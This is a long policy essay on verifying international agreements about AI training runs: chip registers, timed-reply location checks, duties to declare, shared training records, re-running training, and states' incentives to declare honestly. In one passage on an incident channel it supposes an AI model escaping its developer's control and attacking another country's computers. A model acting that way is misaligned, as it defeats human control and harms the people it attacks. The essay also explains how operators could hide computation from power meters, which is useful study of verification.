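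The first list would be the hardest to complete, because many chips are already in use and some owners have reason to hide them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The median would exceed the number of chips in the example cluster. If China registered these chips, it would show Washington where US export controls had failed.

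### 800 launchers and 100,000 chips

New START allowed each country 800 launchers and bombers. The cluster in the example has 100,000 chips, 125 times as many. If the owner replaces 5% of them a year, an assumed but modest rate, it would have to send 5,000 change notices a year, or about 14 a day. The annual total would be more than twice the 2,073 New START messages that the American and Russian centers together exchanged in 2022.

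Computers could handle that many messages, but people could not investigate them all, and most would concern ordinary repairs, so it would make more sense to report repairs in batches. MIRI's draft requires an updated register every 90 days, and each update for this cluster would list about 1,250 replaced chips. Owners could send separate notices only for events that change what someone could train, such as the opening of a new cluster or the sale of a few hundred chips. The draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer. A notice system could keep the 14 days' notice for large transfers and drop the approval.

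Errors also matter less for chips than for missiles, because one missing chip is only a hundred-thousandth of the cluster. Inspectors could therefore check a sample. If 1% of the listed chips were missing and inspectors looked for 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. As with missiles, checking a sample would not detect chips that were never on the list.

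Broken chips need a stricter rule. If an owner falsely reported 5,000 chips as broken in a year, those chips could together perform 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days, enough to pass the EU threshold. For this reason MIRI's draft treats a broken chip as a working one until an official certifies its destruction, and it bans the resale of parts without permission. Under New START, the parties could confirm a missile's destruction by satellite, but satellites cannot observe a chip being crushed indoors, so a witness would have to be present.

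Nobody has built an international register of this kind. *OHGOOD*, a proposal published on LessWrong, would have a non-profit body record each new chip and any transfer, rental or destruction. CNAS wanted the American government to require a notice whenever a controlled chip was exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner, and thought existing law allowed this. Both ideas depend on owners reporting honestly after the first sale. Ansari judges that chip registries are achievable in the near term and need more engineering but no fundamental research.

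### Checking where the chips are

The most popular way to check a chip's location without visiting it is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by slowing the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS is less suitable because its signals are too weak inside data centers and are easy to fake.

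Timed replies could show that a chip registered in Norway had not gone to China, but not whether it was still in cluster NO-0008 or had moved across town. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* mentions a different check, in which neighbouring systems regularly contact one another to confirm that they are still together, though this does not reveal where they are. A register of clusters could use both checks, the first to establish the region and the second to confirm that the group was intact.

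IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research center at Georgetown University, is more cautious, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and saying the weaknesses have received too little attention. It still finds timed replies the best option if inspectors follow up on suspicious results. It recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales, and that an independent operator run the servers.

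The US Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips, and the Commerce Department could choose between inspections, company statements and timed replies. In November it was one of three chip bills under consideration for the annual defence act. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of that association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

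An industry group argues in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that foreign customers would see the tracking as American government control and buy elsewhere. Supporters reply in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require any mechanism that could disable a chip. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill's "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner who knows the date can bring chips back before the inspectors arrive.

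The American plans also provide for checks by only one government. Under an agreement with China, each country would have to let servers trusted by the other contact chips in its data centers. Beijing would be unlikely to accept CSET's suggestion that the American export control agency certify the independent operator. The two governments would need an operator they both trusted, or each would have to run its own servers near the other's borders.

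### Who has to declare

The owner of the chips, the company that operates them, the developer and the country that hosts them can all be different. This caused a problem for American export controls, because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The US government had held since 2009 that providing computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to avoid existing restrictions.

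Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12,000,000, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 of them. The cluster in the example is more than 130 times larger. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

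The rule requires permission, but several of its tests would also work for notices. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a customer counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, so a subsidiary in Singapore does not avoid the rule. The rule adds up computing power across data centers that work as a single unit, and it also applies if an owner puts chips to a different use after the original export.

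Suppose a Chinese developer's subsidiary in Singapore rents 25,000 chips in Malaysia for part of a large run. The chips belong to an American investor, and a Malaysian cloud company operates them. The duties could be divided as follows:

| Party | What it knows | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | The whole plan, including other sites | Write the notice and give it to the Chinese government |
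| Malaysian cloud company | The number of chips reserved and for how long | Confirm the booking to the Malaysian government |
| American investor | Which chips it owns and who operates them | Keep the register up to date |
| Chinese government | What its developer reports | Send the main notice and answer questions |
| Malaysian government | Which clusters are on its territory | Send a second notice for its site |

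The Chinese government has the main duty to give notice because it has authority over the parent company, which knows the total. Malaysia's notice is a check, and a fallback if China has not joined the agreement. If neither country has joined, the run could go ahead without notice.

The cloud company could not replace the developer. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when their total reaches a set fraction of a training threshold. At the speed assumed in the example, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The Malaysian site would supply 54 million in 90 days, so it would never reach the threshold. A warning at half the threshold would come on day 58, long after the run began. The booking would be a better trigger because the cloud company knows about it in advance.

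The American rule depends partly on what a supplier knows, which could encourage suppliers not to ask. A duty to declare should therefore include a duty to ask customers who controls them and what they plan to do. A January 2026 American rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register, offers a precedent by requiring the receiving company to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

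START I offers a precedent for facilities abroad. According to the US Department of Defense, the United States said it would consult the other parties 120 days before declaring a new space launch site outside its territory, and give them the site's name and location. A country whose developers train abroad could likewise identify foreign clusters before their first use, so that the host and home countries agree on each cluster's number before either has to send a notice.

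### Who receives the notice and who may read it

A developer that reports to its own regulator may reveal a good deal, because the regulator can protect its secrets and punish false statements. But the report does not warn a rival country unless the regulator passes it on. The EU's notices, for example, go to the European Commission, and American chip exporters must report some sales to the US government. A notice sent from one government to another does reach the rival, but the receiving government cannot fine a foreign developer, and the sender will want to disclose as little as possible.

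The developer could send its regulator a detailed report, and the regulator would prepare the short notice for other governments, comparing it with the developer's records before sending it. The technical evidence would stay with the regulator unless governments agreed separately to share it. A government could still help its own developer lie, so other governments would also need the chip register and other checks.

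The new American–Chinese channel for AI incidents might carry the notices if the two governments agreed on a standard form and tested the channel regularly. Each notice should go to a named technical office as well as to diplomats, and that office should confirm within a day that it has read it. Confirmation from the foreign ministry alone would not be enough, as Norway's warning in 1995 shows.

If more countries took part, a central office would be simpler. Ten countries that exchange notices in pairs need 45 channels, but only ten if they all report to one center. MIRI's draft uses a central body that shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. The planned US–Russian center in Moscow would also have stored launch notices, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That center never opened, and a central store of training notices would attract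 spies, so the United States and China would do better to start with a direct channel.

The notices should stay confidential. A list of sites and dates would help a thief or saboteur decide when and where to look for a valuable model. Notices could identify clusters only by number, with the addresses in a separate register that fewer people could open, so that an intercepted notice would reveal less. The public could see yearly totals, as it did under New START. But if a country had only one large run in a year, its total would reveal the size of that run, so it might publish a range instead.

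Keeping the information from rival companies would be harder. Chinese officials who learn that an American developer will start a large run in April might tell a Chinese developer, and American officials might likewise tell American developers about Chinese runs. Governments might also use a notice to find chips obtained in violation of export rules. They could promise not to do either, but the sender would have no reliable way to check. The sender could only limit the damage by leaving out whatever the other government did not need to know.

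## Sharing technical records of a training run

A notice limited to what the other government needs to know omits most of the evidence for what it declares. With a chip register, an analyst can check that 100,000 chips could have performed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but not that they performed no more than that. START I required each side to share its telemetry, so neither had to rely on the other's claims about a missile's performance. Records of a training run could serve a similar purpose if they showed how large the declared run was and whether the chips were used for anything else.

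But a missile broadcasts its telemetry, so American ships could record the signal and compare it with the Russian tape. A data center keeps nearly all its data inside the building, so the other government would have little of its own to compare with the records it received, apart from signs such as heat and electricity use.

### What each kind of record shows

| Record | What it shows | What it exposes | How it could mislead |
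|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | When a cluster was busy, and roughly how much it could have computed | The site's working rhythm and its outages | Some operations use so little energy that they are easy to hide |
| Chip-use counters | How many operations each chip performed | How efficiently the developer uses its chips | The operator controls the software that reads them |
| Network traffic | Whether chips worked on one job, and what left the building | The model and its data, unless only fingerprints leave the site | Results can leave inside ordinary output |
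| Training logs | Steps, tokens, dates and interruptions | The training method and its failures | The developer writes them |
| Saved model states | The path from random parameters to the finished model | The model itself | A developer can swap in a model trained elsewhere |

Power readings are among the easiest records to collect, because a meter on the supply cable does not depend on any chip or software that the operator controls. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggested estimating FLOP from energy use, but warned that this might reveal only large violations.

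Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how rough such an estimate is. On an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, a 16-bit operation takes between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip is multiplying. An 8-bit operation can take as little as 0.51. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work:

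largest hidden work = (highest possible energy for the declared work − lowest possible energy for it + uncertainty about idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, where every uncertainty favours the cheat, the declared work fills 42% of a chip's capacity and the readings allow for hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit work runs up to twice as fast. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity behind a reading that an honest run could have produced.

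The 100,000-chip cluster runs at 40% of its peak, close to the worst case, so its power readings might not rule out a hidden run larger than the declared one. This is only a rough guide, because the tests used single chips and the study has no figure for a whole data center.

The limit falls to about 6% only if inspectors, among other things, rerun the declared work, know the chips' clock speed, and assume that the hidden work resembles real language-model computation. Nobody yet has a usable way to check the clock speed. Power readings are therefore better evidence of when a cluster was busy than of how much it computed.

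Counters on the chips would measure a training run's size more directly. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips. But Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and an operator who controls the chip's software could alter the readings.

Network traffic between chips can show whether thousands of them are working on one model, since they must constantly exchange corrections to its parameters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a device for the data center's connections to the outside world, which would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of everything that goes in or out. Anyone who has the data can compute the hash again, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.

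The other government would receive only the hashes. It could later choose a random sample and ask for the underlying data to be checked at a secure facility. If the developer had misreported 0.1% of the records, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96% chance of revealing this.

This device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the building, not to measure a run's size. Its protection is incomplete, because a model's answers can vary slightly for technical reasons and an operator could hide information in that variation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips at a site could secretly send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, but it still has to be built and tested.

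Training logs are the easiest records to share and to fabricate. They are more useful when a second company holds records to check them against, such as a cloud provider's bills for chip-hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that enough of its chip-hours went to something other than a large training run.

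Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips has only served users for 90 days. It had 216 million chip-hours available, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million. The operator would have to account for at least 68% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run, so it could keep nearly a third of its work entirely private. (If a hidden run used the chips more efficiently, the operator would have to account for more.)

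Saved model states are the most informative record. Developers save the parameters regularly so that they can resume after a fault, and a full series would show how the model developed from random numbers. But whoever obtains the last saved state has the model. Methods for proving a run's size are therefore designed to use these states without handing them over.

### Records signed by the chip

Ansari describes one design in which software built into each chip would regularly compute a hash of the model's parameters and store it or send it to a server that the other government trusts. The chip could sign the hash with its secret key. Inspectors would later choose some chips and ask the developer for a training record that explains their hashes. The hashes' dates would show when the run took place. The chips would also have to count their operations and sign the totals to prove the run's size.

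Nvidia already sells chips that can sign a statement of which software they have loaded. But Ansari wrote in April that the protected mode did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and every large training run is spread this way. The tamper-resistant counting circuits in one proposal would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, so the extra silicon would be cheap. Developing the circuits could take 18 months to four years, and it would take about four more years for enough data centers to have the new chips.

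The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus on whether verification hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

The pessimists have a good argument about trust. China would have to believe a signature from a chip that an American company designed, and the United States would have the same problem with Chinese chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, recommends giving very low priority to AI chips that both rivals trust. It cites researchers who sabotaged a chip during manufacture in a way that was hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

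### Running part of the training again

Inspectors could instead repeat a small part of the run. The developer sends the other government a hash of each saved state as training proceeds, so that it cannot rewrite the record afterwards. Later the inspectors pick two neighbouring states at random, load the first, repeat the training between them and check that they arrive at the second.

Suppose the developer of the 90-day run saves the model 10,000 times, or about every 13 minutes. Each stretch of training between saves takes 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 chips could repeat in less than 22 hours. If 5% of the stretches were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The checks would take those chips 54 days and use 0.6% of the original computation. For a model with a trillion parameters, each saved state would take up at least 2 terabytes, so the developer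 would have to store at least 20,000 terabytes, which a company with 100,000 AI chips could afford.

Random checks are much worse at finding one big lie. A developer could train a better model elsewhere and insert it once, between two accurately reported stretches of training. Checking 60 of 10,000 stretches at random would have only a 0.6% chance of finding the false one. Inspectors should therefore also check the stretches in which the model changed most.

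Even a perfect result can prove that the declared run took place without proving that the developer did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines re-running with sensors such as power meters. The declared jobs would have to add up to the total estimated from the sensors. The results of the 2026 study of power readings, which Mauricio Baker also co-wrote, make this combination less reassuring than it looked in 2025.

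The checks have to run somewhere neither side can steal from the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a data center that both sides trust. Cankaya prefers a sealed room on the developer's site, where each government has its own computers. Both sets of computers receive the same data, repeat the same calculation and release a result only if their answers match. If a sample passes, the other government learns only that it passed. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The 1,000 chips in the example would be 1%.

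Re-running the same training computation may not reproduce the original result exactly. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences can grow over many training steps. Engineers can keep the order the same each time. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software in 2026 that does this for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed, but the tests they cite mostly concern running models rather than training them. Ansari rates proof of training from saved states as still in need of research. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial re-run.

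### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had carried out a certain number of training steps, without needing a sealed room. In practice, this is far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a modest image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and each step in training a large language model requires vastly more computation.

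Their own method skips the training steps. The developer commits to the finished model by publishing something similar to a hash of its parameters. The auditor then chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and the auditor could check each in under half a second. These times cover only the main operations. If proof time kept growing in proportion to model size, a proof for a model with a trillion parameters would take nearly three hours.

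The method doesn't prove the size of a run, because a small run with good algorithms could produce the same result as a large run with poor ones. It would be more useful for a threshold based on loss, because the auditor chooses the test text only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer can't train the model on that text. But the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which many leading developers keep secret.

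Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for later, if they improve enough. Treaty writers have been more hopeful, and four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include some form of cryptographic proof of training. Three include re-running declared work, and seven include on-site human inspectors, who would need no new technology.

### Applying the telemetry rules

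START I required an explanation of each telemetry tape's format, and training records would need one too. A power reading is of little use unless the reader knows which racks the meter covers. To repeat a stretch of training, inspectors need the code, the order of the data, the random numbers and the software versions. This information is much more sensitive than a tape's format, because the code shows how the developer trains its models. The other government could be told which racks each meter covers, but the information needed to repeat training from the saved states should go only into the sealed room.

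The complaint procedure would have to be faster than START I's. Getting a readable tape under that treaty could take 140 days, longer than the whole 90-day run. If the developer delivered records every week, the other side could have a few days to report a gap and the developer a few days to explain it.

Most gaps would have innocent causes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. At that rate, the example cluster would have 48 failures a day and more than 4,300 during the run, so the two sides would need to agree in advance on how many gaps are normal. Cankaya and colleagues sensibly suggest that a developer should fail the check if it cannot produce data that matches a hash, but that the two sides should investigate if a re-run gives a different answer, because the cause could be a technical fault.

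A government may also be unwilling to complain. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that states have tended not to demand formal inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. It proposes that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. A milder version would automatically trigger a request for an explanation, so neither government would have to make an accusation.

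New START required both countries to share recordings of the same number of launches, but each could choose its least interesting ones. A random draw would fix this for training runs. Each side could commit to a secret number, then both would reveal their numbers, and the combined result would select the runs. Cankaya and colleagues use the same procedure to generate random numbers that neither side can control. Sharing records of the same number of runs would still be lopsided if one country declared 20 runs a year and the other declared four, because two runs from each would be a tenth of the first country's total and half of the second's.

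Both governments would also want to exclude military and intelligence work. If they excluded whole data centers, those would be the obvious places for an undeclared run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes small groups of chips whose outside connections are too slow for ordinary large-scale training. Secret work could run on these groups while inspectors checked only the connections. But this safeguard is weakening. Ansari reports that companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents.

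### Why a ban on encryption would not work

START I banned the encryption of telemetry on nearly every flight. A similar ban for AI developers would be reckless, because anyone who intercepted a model's parameters could use the model straight away, whereas someone who intercepted a missile's telemetry learned about the missile but still had to build one. The ban would expose developers to criminals as well as to the rival government.

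A duty to keep the encryption keys would be a better counterpart. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, the monitoring device can hash traffic that is still encrypted. The developer stores each session's key with the original data. After the session has ended and the key is no longer in use, computers in a secure facility use it to decrypt a sample. The developer keeps its protection against theft but cannot use encryption to refuse a check. If it claimed to have lost a key, the two sides should treat the sample as missing data, which would count as a failed check.

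A narrower ban on interfering with the agreed measurements, for example by routing electricity around a meter, would also make sense. A ban on disguising a cluster's power use would be harder to apply because operators have legitimate reasons to smooth out sudden swings in demand. Inspectors would have to judge the operator's purpose, and SALT II's rule on encryption shows that such a test can work badly.

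### Separating the proof from the secrets

Daley sets a demanding standard for all such records, which he calls "filterability". The evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else the data reveals. A promise by inspectors to ignore the rest would not be enough, and the developer's side should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it unproven that any system could meet this standard against a determined state.

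Shared records can reveal more as analysis improves. An analyst could use even monthly computing totals to estimate how often a company starts new experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers, these records might reveal when the next model is due. The other government can also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI, so a developer has to consider what the records might reveal then as well as now.

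In their research on power readings, Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might detect the chips' clock speed, which would make it harder to hide work. They also cite earlier experiments in which researchers used a chip's magnetic emissions to work out a model's architecture. The antenna could therefore give inspectors better evidence of compliance but also help spies learn about the model.

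Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more optimistic and argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing state or company secrets. The hash-based designs partly support this view. As long as the hash function remains secure, better analysis will not recover a model from a stored hash. Cankaya even wants inspectors to recheck old records with newer software, which would make cheating riskier. The developer can accept this more easily because the data stays on its own site and only the result leaves.

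Researchers are also trying to limit how much inspectors can learn from their questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that examines private files inside a protected part of a computer and answers a limited number of questions about them. The limit keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, equivalent to 80 yes-or-no answers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) covers another part of Daley's standard. It describes a system that must record each disclosure in a protected ledger before making it. The system protects the data of people who use AI services, but a developer could use a similar ledger to see what an inspection had disclosed.

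Even a few bits within these limits can be valuable. Ten bits can specify one of 1,024 values, so 80 bits could reveal eight important training settings with reasonable precision, and further sessions could reveal more. Both systems also depend on protected computing hardware, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the confidential computing now available is probably not secure against everything a state could do.

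Daley makes a similar point about recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The research offers a method, but it doesn't show that a whole inspection system would be safe from a hostile government that also has spies and satellites. He recommends testing what each record reveals after repeated questions and in combination with other sources, and limiting how long inspectors may keep the records.

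If developers share less because they fear spying, the other government will have more doubts about compliance. Opponents of the agreement can then use those doubts to demand more access, which renews the fear of spying. A notice system could keep these demands smaller than a ban would, because inspectors would need to confirm only the size and dates of a run.

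## Whether anyone would have reason to declare honestly

Records of a training run can show whether a declaration was true, but they are of little use if the developer declares nothing. A government decides whether to send a notice before any inspector gets involved, and it will send an honest one only if it expects to benefit. Launch notices meet that test. The case for expecting the same of training notices rests on four premises:

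1. Both sides lose more from surprise than they gain by it.
2. The other side would probably notice a false or missing notice.
3. The notice itself gives little away.
4. The side that receives the warning can do something useful in time.

### Who loses from surprise

The first premise holds for missile tests, because an unannounced test could provoke a nuclear strike. It fails only for a real attack, because the attacker wants surprise.

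The most developed example for AI is Daley's test case, a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. It would cover every training run above a set amount of computation on listed types of chip. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical body run by both governments would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

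Daley assumes, but does not try to prove, that both governments want to avoid surprise. His argument also requires that neither side expects to win the race for good, and that the burden of an emergency effort to catch up outweighs the benefit of secrecy. But the country that is surprised bears that burden, while the country that kept the secret gets the benefit. The comparison can therefore persuade a government only if it thinks it might be the one surprised.

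A government that expects to win has no such worry. Daley concedes that if a large enough lead brings a decisive and durable advantage, a warning weakens that advantage. The country that is behind would welcome the agreement, but the leader would have no reason to join.

The leader might still declare honestly because it can't be sure its lead will last, or even that it is ahead. Secrecy also frightens rivals, and a rival that imagines a hidden run might race harder or try sabotage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* mentions the value of reassuring adversaries that there are no secret clusters or training runs. Both reasons should matter to a government that expects a long, close race. They matter much less to one that believes it is months from a decisive lead, because it needs to keep the secret only once. Training notices would therefore be least reliable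 when a government believed it was close to such a lead, which is also when its rivals would most need them.

Alerts about AI accidents are a closer match for launch notices. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Suppose an American model escapes its developer's control and attacks Chinese computers. Washington would want Beijing to know at once that it had not ordered the attack, so the alert would protect the country that sent it. This may be why the two governments could agree on incidents despite the mistrust described in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). As of mid-November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China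 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Who would notice a missing notice

If Russia launched an ICBM without notice, American satellites and radars should detect it within minutes, so Russia would be caught breaking its promise and would gain nothing. No sensor detects a training run in the same way. An intelligence service would have to find an undeclared data center, or work out that a known one was doing undeclared work.

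In their July survey of eight proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten examined how hard it would be to find data centers of different sizes. The last column of the table shows how long each data center would take to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, assuming each chip runs at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| H100 chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
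| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 29 days |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for an ordinary building of that size | 289 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

Software that searches satellite pictures for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts in one test and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the result is fairly reassuring, since a cluster small enough to escape notice would need most of a year or longer to reach it. But if algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, then two years from now, training a model of the same ability will take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A cluster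 of 10,000 chips could do that in eight days, and one of 1,000 chips in less than three months.

The table also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Wasil and colleagues, who reviewed ten verification methods in 2024, suggest that a state could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data center inside a power plant, where its consumption would not stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a state might power 100,000 chips without using the public grid. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The cluster in the earlier examples is at the top of that range.

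Electricity records have a different weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts shows up in a utility's data, but it could come from a smelter, paper mill or cryptocurrency mine, since these also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

Counting chips can show how much computing power is missing, even if it can't show where it is. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the chips to particular buildings, though it looked only for large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a tenth of them would be enough for the example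 cluster. Customs and bank records could help trace more chips by revealing unusual imports or payments, unless the buyer used shell companies. Baker and colleagues would also consult suppliers of other specialised data center equipment.

People may be the best source of evidence about a secret run. A run on 100,000 chips needs engineers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Wasil and colleagues recommend offering informants anonymous channels, legal protection and money. They cite the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In one case Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million and the informants received $83 million. Since a determined government could stop its employees from contacting anyone, they also suggest regular face-to-face interviews. These would be easier to arrange in the United States than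 in China, and an American engineer would have less to fear from speaking up.

Three independent methods that each had a 40% chance of finding a site would have a 78% chance together (1 − 0.6^3). In practice the combined chance is lower because the methods are not independent. An underground site with its own reactor, for example, would evade both satellites and electricity records.

None of this would reveal an undeclared run in a known data center, because a cluster training a model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research (2026)* notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint. Once a government has a legitimate reason to own the chips, its rival has to rely on power readings, chip-hour accounts and informants to learn how they are being used. The rival might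 well discover a very large secret run eventually, but by then the developer may have copied the finished model, and the discovery would come too late to serve as a warning.

### What honest declaration gives away

A launch notice gives a rival only a day's warning of a launch, but a training notice reveals plans that the rival could not see from space. Because it is so hard to tell when a government has failed to declare a training run, the other government will also want further checks, which reveal even more.

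Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented most arms control agreements. In their model, one state could arm secretly and another wants assurance that it isn't doing so. The agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating. But if the monitoring exposes too many weaknesses, the monitoring state will do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. When the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both would gain from one. The model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether the suspected state was arming, the two could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because that state could allow more monitoring.

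Iraq shows how an honest government can look guilty. It had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programs. The same office protected Saddam, and the CIA, which was helping his opponents, had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had weapons. A government that blocked checks for secret training runs might be hiding a run, or it might be protecting an intelligence agency's computers in the same building.

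Countries may also want secrecy to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared it was, or what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A country that was behind in AI might likewise refuse to declare its training runs because they would look small, while a leading country might refuse because declarations would reveal its plans.

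*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares two kinds of technology, and Daley places AI clusters between them. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything civilian, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but it can do commercial, scientific and intelligence work in the same week.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while revealing less. In the talks that led to the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility, with a sensor that would detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. A training notice with a few fixed entries would also restrict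 what each side reveals. Because the notice would not limit training itself, a government might accept more doubt about compliance than it would under a ban. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could do the checking and report only the result, but each side would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it.

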